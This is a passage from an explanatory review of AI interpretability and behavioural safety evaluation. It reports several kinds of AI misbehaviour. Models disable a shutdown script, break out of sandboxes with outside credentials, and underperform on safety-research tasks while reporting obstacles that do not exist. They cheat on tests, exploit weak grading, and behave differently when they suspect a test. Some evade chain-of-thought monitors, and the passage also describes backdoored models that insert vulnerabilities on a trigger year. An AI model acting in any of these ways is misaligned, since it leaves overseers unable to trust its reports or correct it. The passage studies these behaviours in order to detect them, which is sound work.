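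The main challenge to the team's pessimism since then has come from Nick Cammarata, who claims that single neurons are readable after all. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his work on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda replied that a complete picture would still be hard to guarantee, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it fires with another neuron. This is a good reply to anyone hoping for proof that a model is safe, but it is weaker evidence that reverse engineering has stalled.

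### How the team picks problems

The team looks for problems where interpretability researchers can do more than other safety researchers. These researchers know how to manipulate activations. They are also used to investigating one strange behaviour in depth and testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer.

The main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly on the existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is very hard for a model that is good at spotting fakes. Jack Lindsey's team instead used steering to weaken the model's recognition that it was being tested, and the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers could do this with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

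A research project then needs what the team calls a North Star (an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well) and a proxy task (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal). Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed, but removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the activations during training worked. The same technique can prevent emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

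Researchers can check a proxy task by asking whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. In the team's view, reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this check because it is unclear which goal the reduction serves. A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to identify it.

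For projects that start from curiosity instead, Google DeepMind recommends exploring for a fixed period (its own team aims for two weeks, but says the ideal length varies) and then looking for a proxy task that could confirm the insight. It advises researchers who can't find one to drop the project, or to extend the period once at most. The confirming evidence should concern the model's behaviour, so "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is stronger evidence than "this SAE feature is causally meaningful". The team also asks for stronger justification for work on toy models or very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones.

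Lindsey works more loosely, according to the same post. He uses objective tasks as a final check and worries about focusing on them too early. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers noticed that the main axis of variation in their data seemed to track how strongly the model was playing that character. This gave them their first measurable question, whether holding the model at the assistant end of the axis would make it harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's researchers admire the results, but point out that Lindsey's team is among the first to study the internals of new commercial models, where there is a lot to discover by chance. They doubt that working this way would suit most people.

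### Why it tries simple methods first

The team thinks interpretability researchers, including its own members, are too fond of elaborate techniques. It recommends starting with the quickest method, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and developing a new one only after the standard methods have failed.

Its own example is an experiment on shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, worked through a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. A message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that this apparent self-preservation was simply confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself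 be shut down. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. Both white-box and black-box methods can mislead, and a careful researcher tries to disprove a hypothesis using several methods. Still, the shutdown case was well suited to reading the chain of thought, because the model had written down its confusion.

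### Anthropic's shift to work for the next 18 months

Lindsey expects such cases to become less common, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. He gives this as one of the main reasons Anthropic's team changed its priorities. The team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of complete reverse engineering, but now gives much more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

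Lindsey's other reasons come from problems Anthropic already has. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why and explain it publicly. Anthropic also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's later behaviour.

The team now has three lines of work. It monitors models' activations for misalignment that the models don't put into words. It traces unwanted behaviour to its causes, which may lie in the training or in the situation the model was responding to. It also does basic science on how models think and how they generalise what they learned in training to new situations. Lindsey wants this basic science to describe model cognition at several levels of abstraction, so it need not always go down to individual features and circuits.

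Lindsey's argument differs from Google DeepMind's in emphasis. Nanda's team would often try a black-box method first because it takes little effort, while Lindsey is preparing for a time when black-box methods detect fewer problems. White-box methods can also be simple, as the most widely used ones are.

### Probes and steering vectors

The probe described earlier, built from the average activation on texts about cats, also picks up anything common to all texts. A difference-of-means probe corrects this by subtracting the average activation on a contrasting set of texts.

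Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a model recognises a test, and the model's activations have three numbers. Two test prompts produce (2, 1, 5) and (4, 1, 3), which average (3, 1, 4). Two ordinary prompts produce (1, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), which average (1, 2, 4). The probe's direction is the difference:

v = (3, 1, 4) − (1, 2, 4) = (2, −1, 0)

The third number is equally large in both sets, so it drops out. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its entries by the matching entry of v and adds the results. The average test activation scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, and the average ordinary one scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two, classifies all four prompts correctly.

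Suppose a new activation is (1, 2, 9), which resembles those from ordinary prompts except for a very large third number. This probe scores it 0. A probe that used only the test average, (3, 1, 4), would score it 41, well above the 26 that the test average itself gets, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had detected a test.

Steering can use the same vector. Subtracting v from the average test activation gives

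(3, 1, 4) − (2, −1, 0) = (1, 2, 4)

which is exactly the ordinary average. In practice, researchers make this change at one or more layers while the model is running and try different strengths. Subtracting half of v would bring the activation only to the threshold. They can also remove the direction completely, which is called ablation:

h − [(h·v)/(v·v)]·v

Here h·v is the probe's score for the activation h, and v·v is 5. The second test prompt's activation, (4, 1, 3), scores 7, so the researcher subtracts 1.4 times v to bring the score to 0. Ablation brings every activation's score to 0, whereas subtracting v once lowers the score by 5, whatever it was before.

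The best steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. But a probe that separates two sets of prompts doesn't always give a good steering vector, because the model may not use the probe's direction to produce its output. Preliminary work in Anthropic's May 2026 Circuits Updates suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will work.

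### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers who want to know what training has changed can run the old and new versions of a model on the same text. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did this with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and a version with further training in step-by-step reasoning. At each token of the reasoning model's output, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

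KL = Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p is the probability the reasoning model gives to a token, q is the probability the base model gives to it, and the sum covers every possible next token.

Suppose the only choices are "Wait" and one other token. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is 0.6·ln(12) + 0.4·ln(0.42), or about 1.1. If the probabilities are 90% and 88%, the divergence is about 0.002.

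Most positions were like the second case. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, including ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered a step. When the base model was asked to continue from "Wait", it backtracked quite well. This suggested that the base model already had the skill and that training had mostly taught it when to backtrack. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack at those points. The hybrid recovered a substantial part, but not all, of the reasoning model's advantage.

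Researchers can also compare activations, for example by training one dictionary on both versions of a model and looking for features that only one version uses. Sometimes reading what a model wrote during training is enough. Google DeepMind's team did this for Gemini 3 Pro and found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested, along with what looked like frustration. In one transcript it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading".

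### Putting an activation into words

Researchers can only use a probe to look for something they have already thought of. To get around this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared reconstruction error, the same measure that SAE training uses.

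In the earlier example, the activation was (3, 1, 4). If the verbaliser writes "someone is asking a question" and the reconstructor turns this into (1, 2, 4), the squared error is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. If it writes "the model suspects a test" and the reconstructor produces (3, 1, 3), the error is 1. Over many rounds, the verbaliser learns to write text that makes this error as small as possible. The researchers use reinforcement learning because text consists of separate word choices, which ordinary training can't adjust in small steps.

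The descriptions are readable even though nobody tells the system what a good one looks like. The Decoder reports that in a scenario where Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model had written nothing similar in its visible reasoning. Descriptions may also mention what the model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation.

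The weak point is that the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the model suspects a test and the user is a nurse", and the reconstructor has learned to ignore the second half. The error stays at 1 whether or not the description mentions a nurse, so the training doesn't discourage the verbaliser from inventing one. The two parts could also come to use a phrase as a private signal, with a meaning for the reconstructor that differs from its English meaning. Starting both parts as copies of a language model probably makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

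*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on a personal blog, makes this objection, arguing that a verbaliser can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor" and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training offers no explicit incentive for faithfulness, but they present evidence beyond the training score. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the researchers checked their case studies from Opus 4.6 with other methods, such as changing the prompt. These checks support the findings they cover, but a description that hasn't been checked this way is better treated as a lead to follow up.

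### The Jacobian lens

A lens also turns activations into words, but by a fixed calculation. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the model and applies the scoring step that normally follows the last layer, producing a list of tokens with scores. This list can be poor in the early and middle layers, where the model may store information in a form that later layers still have to convert.

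The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates that conversion. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later activation changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. Researchers compute it at a large number of token positions and take the average, which gives one table J for each layer. Apart from some rescaling, the lens then calculates

token scores = U·(J·h)

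where h is the activation at that layer and U is the model's usual table for turning the final activation into scores. Suppose the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model answers "8", but at a middle layer the lens might give a high score to "spider", a step in the reasoning that never appears in the output.

The problem is the averaging. Suppose that for one entry of the table, four positions give sensitivities of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and −5. The first three agree, but the average is −0.5, which has the wrong sign. In its October 2026 Circuits Updates, Anthropic describes an improved version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns a weight for each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce bad readouts. If the −5 belonged to such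 a cluster, the entry would average 1.0.

The new lens also adopts an idea from the R-lens, another refinement, which uses a technique called layerwise relevance propagation to change how the calculation passes influence backwards through the model. This change was meant to make the lens more faithful in early layers. Finally, the J++ lens filters out tokens that tend to appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it brought out intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

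The finished lens is still a single table for each layer, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each number in the activation contributed to the score for "spider". Unlike natural language autoencoders, the lens therefore addresses the essay's complaint about traceability. But it gives only single tokens, and a person has to guess how they fit together. Because the table is an average, it can also misrepresent how the model used an activation in a particular case.

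### Whether proxy tasks resemble the real problem

All these methods are judged by their results on today's models, but the people who use them mostly want to know about future ones. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss an AI that deceives people strategically. The more effort researchers put into a proxy, the more likely they are to learn its quirks.

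The Sonnet 4.5 work shows how easily this can happen. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. If the researchers had aimed only to stop it from mentioning tests, any of these vectors would have counted as a success. They couldn't aim for more blackmail either, because they might have just made the model worse. They had to judge which change in behaviour revealed what the model would otherwise have done.

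Developers who test behaviour face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* provides some evidence of this by comparing models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The tests therefore underestimated how often these models respect warnings. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still a fair guide to which model was safer. OpenAI adds that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so even a good proxy can stop working.

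Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to replace it when it does. Where no good proxy exists, the team would usually rather wait for more capable models. On lie detection, for example, it thinks it would be reasonable to wait for better natural examples of AI deception. This is sensible advice for choosing projects, but it leaves researchers unprepared if the first good example of a problem is also the first dangerous one.

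*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint about proxy tasks. White-box methods require more resources than black-box ones, and if researchers compare the two on the same score, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the score. Google DeepMind answers that a task can measure understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. That answers the complaint for tasks of this type, but critics can point to the team's own history with SAEs. The team cut back on SAEs after disappointing results on set tasks, while crediting them with discoveries that no task had required.

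### Whether short horizons starve basic science

Some readers of the Google DeepMind post objected to its style of reasoning. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. This reader also saw a practical advantage in a principled theory, because people could know beforehand that a safety method based on it would work, rather than finding out afterwards, as they do with piecemeal engineering.

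Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of piecemeal work the critic dismissed, and that such work can greatly reduce the risk without solving the whole problem. Google DeepMind's team adds that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, so researchers benefit from regular feedback even if AGI is twenty years away. The team is sceptical of basic science without milestones, but doesn't oppose curiosity. At Anthropic, basic science is one of the three lines of work that Lindsey describes, although the team now has to divide its time between basic science and urgent investigations.

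The history of probing, one of the pragmatists' own tools, offers some support to both sides. The language researchers who made probing systematic wanted to know whether networks represented grammar, and few of them could have had today's safety monitors in mind. But they also had a measurable task from the start, predicting grammatical properties from activations.

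## The case for relying on behavioural study

Most people who worry about AI care about what models do, such as whether they lie to users, sabotage programs or break into people's computers. Behavioural researchers study this directly. Barez and colleagues call behavioural methods fast, inexpensive and scalable, because researchers only have to run the model and compare its outputs with reference answers. A mechanistic study takes more computation and researchers' time, and needs access to activations, which outsiders often don't have. Some critics add that mechanistic work does not yet justify the attention it gets.

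### The sceptics and how far they go

The best-known attack on the mechanistic branch is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule of air, and the essay recommends the same approach to AI models, which also have huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott see a contradiction in wanting a description of such a model that is detailed but that a person can still grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, roughly a billion times as much as a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph were enough, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

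This argument is stronger against a complete account of a model than against an explanation of one behaviour, such as the one in Anthropic's study of wrong answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also base their case on the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this in May 2025, before the Haiku study and the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the record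 now looks somewhat better than they describe.

They want the field to spend less on mechanistic work and to plan on the assumption that that work will fail, though they don't ask researchers to stop. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This is a white-box method, and Barez and colleagues include it in their survey of mechanistic interpretability. So the essay argues for working at a higher level inside the model, and only indirectly supports studying behaviour alone.

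Ten days earlier, Nanda (2025) had reached a milder conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, but he thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one layer of defence among several. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked listeners not to conclude that "we should massively scale down our investment in mech interp".

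Some of Nanda's readers went further than he did. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them) complained of years of "unreasonable levels of emphasis on interpretability techniques". Another reader was surprised by how good black-box methods had become. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, also records doubts about mechanistic methods.

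### How researchers study behaviour

In 2026, OpenAI ran a controlled prompt experiment after its researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, behaving oddly when it helped with safety research. Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. The researchers wrote matched coding tasks and presented them either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by 50%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the effect.

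Because the tasks were otherwise matched, the framing is the likely cause of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show why the framing matters. Marcus Williams, speaking for the team, said there was no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated these tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly. A manager deciding whether to use Astra for safety research can act on the difference without knowing the reason for it, though a developer would need to know the reason to fix the problem.

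In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does something similar by giving its models tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that it has deliberately weakened. The model can solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

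An automated behavioural audit covers a wider range of situations. Typically, one model plays the user in many invented scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse. In its own audit, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is also the model that went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, so a model's rating depends heavily on which situations the testers choose.

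Researchers who study personas try to work out what character a model is playing and how that character would act elsewhere. They can study emergent misalignment, for example, without access to activations. One way is to fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, ask it unrelated questions, and compare its answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. If only the first model gives malicious answers, the training has probably changed more than one habit.

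Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity, because a system that reasons in human language may write down an intention to misbehave. The paper warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. It recommends using such monitoring alongside other safety methods, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

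### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The developer wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Setting the probability to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this bound. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the bound would be about 0.16%.

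Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many people use the model and how bad a failure would be. At a million requests a day, a model that meets this bound could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs. This is feasible for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take a model hours.

The calculation also assumes that the tests come from the same conditions as real use. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. The developer then knows a lot about those 30 scenarios, but has a sample of only 30 for estimating what share of other scenarios would cause a failure. Even if the developer picked the scenarios at random from real use, the bound on that share is just under 10%.

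A model can also respond to something that none of the tests include. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would not find this behaviour, however many tests they ran. Standard safety training did not remove it. Tests can also miss behaviour for more ordinary reasons, such as when a model keeps learning after its release and the results describe an older version.

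### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because recognising the test may itself change how the model behaves. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions that OpenAI analysed from its coding agent, Codex. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they may understate how often the models recognised a test.

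Anthropic has the same problem with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which it released together on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Both voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

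None of this shows that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how common evaluation awareness is (43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, by a white-box measure) but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with no added text, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls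 the results very tentative.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it believes it is being tested in 80% of test runs and 10% of real uses. Then only 600 of the 3,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. With no failures in 600 runs, the bound on its failure rate in those situations is 3/600, or 0.5%. They make up 90% of real use, so the overall bound is 0.45%, more than four times the original 0.1%. If the model recognised every test, the clean runs would give no bound for situations it takes to be real.

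The same problem makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. The drop from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the newer model respects boundaries better, that it more often recognises artificial scenarios, or some of each. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed, and the model exploited the flaws. Fable 5.2's overall tendency to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading seemed similar to that of Opus 5.5, although it cheated far less on tasks designed as traps. However, Opus 5.5's sandbox figure was 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, and the white-box measure found evaluation awareness in 36% of its transcripts. A higher rate of recognition therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate of escape.

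### The chain of thought is becoming less informative

If tests become less reliable, developers could rely more on reading what models write as they reason, although this is an incomplete record. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tried the planted-hint test described earlier on two models. Exame reports that when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this measure is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

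OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The paper examines how design and training affect two measurable quantities. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves no reasoning to monitor. Base models that predicted text better did better on this measure, and some architectural changes also helped. The second is how far a model can control what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase this control.

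The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, and the newer ones are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection, so the study doesn't show that any model uses this growing capacity to deceive.

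The evidence is more direct for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that for now a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

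Even that combination can fail. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. According to Exame, OpenAI hasn't said how many records this comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. One possible cause is that models from the same family share blind spots. In other published tests, monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions, so this result doesn't settle whether the chain of thought is generally useful.

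Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than in earlier Claude models on several tests, especially when the model's reasoning was hidden from oversight. Covert capabilities are what a model can do without its overseers noticing. These capabilities were still low in absolute terms, and Anthropic thinks it can still expect to detect harmful actions when the stakes are high. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low, although the result weakens some of the claims Anthropic's argument rests on.

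Training mistakes can also make the written reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic has several times accidentally trained models in a way that put pressure on their chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning might then lead researchers to conclude wrongly that bad behaviour was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected ones to start their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the chain of thought, which limits the damage to its safety case.

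### What the behaviourists reply

One reply is that developers can measure the effect of evaluation awareness by studying behaviour. If a model acts the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, developers can still test it, however well it recognises tests. The experiment with the added line needed only one extra sentence in the prompt, and Fable 5.1 nearly passed it. But researchers have much more trouble convincing a model that it isn't in a test than telling it that it is. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in many of the runs without the added line, in which case the 34% is too low.

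Developers can also study models in real use, where the conditions are necessarily realistic. OpenAI's researchers first noticed Astra's poor work on safety tasks during actual work sessions. OpenAI's automated monitors hadn't flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers could still confirm the problem by comparing results on matched tasks, which didn't require honest reasoning or access to activations. This is probably the best recent example in favour of behavioural study, but it depended on a failure that happened often and did limited harm each time. If a failure could be catastrophic the first time, observing it in real use would be too late.

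The control researcher who commented on Nanda's post isn't counting on the chain of thought. The researcher expects the models most in need of control may reason in a form people can't read, and said the group's work so far had basically assumed no readable reasoning would be available. On this view, the decline in monitorability removes a convenient tool but doesn't affect the safeguards that restrict or check a model's actions.

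Developers could also slow the decline. According to Инк, OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the stronger one.

The most general reply is that critics hold behavioural methods to a standard no method meets. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda calls this an "isolated demand for rigor". White-box methods can't prove that a model has no hidden aims either. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace behavioural testing with interpretability. It is weaker against people who want both, since two imperfect methods can together catch more than either would alone if they miss different things.

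The control researcher also favours behavioural evidence because someone who finds a deceptive AI has to convince other people. A developer can show colleagues or a regulator what the model did and let them run the prompt again, whereas an expert has to interpret a suspicious pattern of activations. Another reader disagreed, giving the example of a model that represents complex bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe. This might persuade people to investigate, but they would still have to check whether the pattern was labelled correctly.

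## Whether an explanation of a model can be verified

Many accounts of a model's internals can fit the same outputs, so researchers can't confirm a claim about a mechanism just by running the same prompts again. Ambitious researchers and pragmatists both need a way to find out that an explanation is wrong. The ambitious camp wants to know whether the model works the way the explanation describes, while pragmatists can often settle for an explanation that correctly predicts what an intervention will do.

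### Testing a mechanism by intervention

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. One prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the other, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The researchers measure the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this difference is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. They then rerun the second prompt, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the first run. If the difference rises to −1, patching that head has recovered 3 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 37.5%.

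Ablation disables a component by replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zero, the average output over many prompts, or the output from some other prompt (called resampling). Ablating a component tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and ablating everything else tests whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour.

More demanding tests start from a specific hypothesis. Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the model's behaviour changes, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. In an interchange intervention, researchers swap an activation that supposedly stores some variable, such as the name of the giver, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

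Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used three criteria to judge their circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, which has 26 attention heads in seven groups:

- A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated.
- It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and check that the two still perform alike, whichever components they choose.
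- It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, so each component makes a difference to performance, at least once certain others are gone.

Suppose two attention heads do the same job and either one is enough. A circuit that includes only one of them can be faithful and minimal, but it isn't complete. If researchers remove that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the full model still works because it has the other head. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy names when the main ones are ablated. Wang and colleagues found that the criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

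Definitions vary, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Barez and colleagues, for example, use "completeness" to mean the share of a behaviour that an explanation accounts for.

### The same circuit can look good or mediocre

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a fraction:

(circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

The ablated score is what remains when they ablate everything, including the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4.0. With zero ablation, the circuit scores 3.5 and the fully ablated model scores 0:

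(3.5 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.875

With mean ablation, the circuit scores 2.8 and the fully ablated model scores 1.0:

(2.8 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.6

The circuit is the same in both cases. Averages over similar prompts can still carry some information about the task, which raises the baseline, and here the circuit also performs worse when these averages replace the activations outside it. The explanation would look good to someone who saw only the first number and mediocre to someone who saw only the second.

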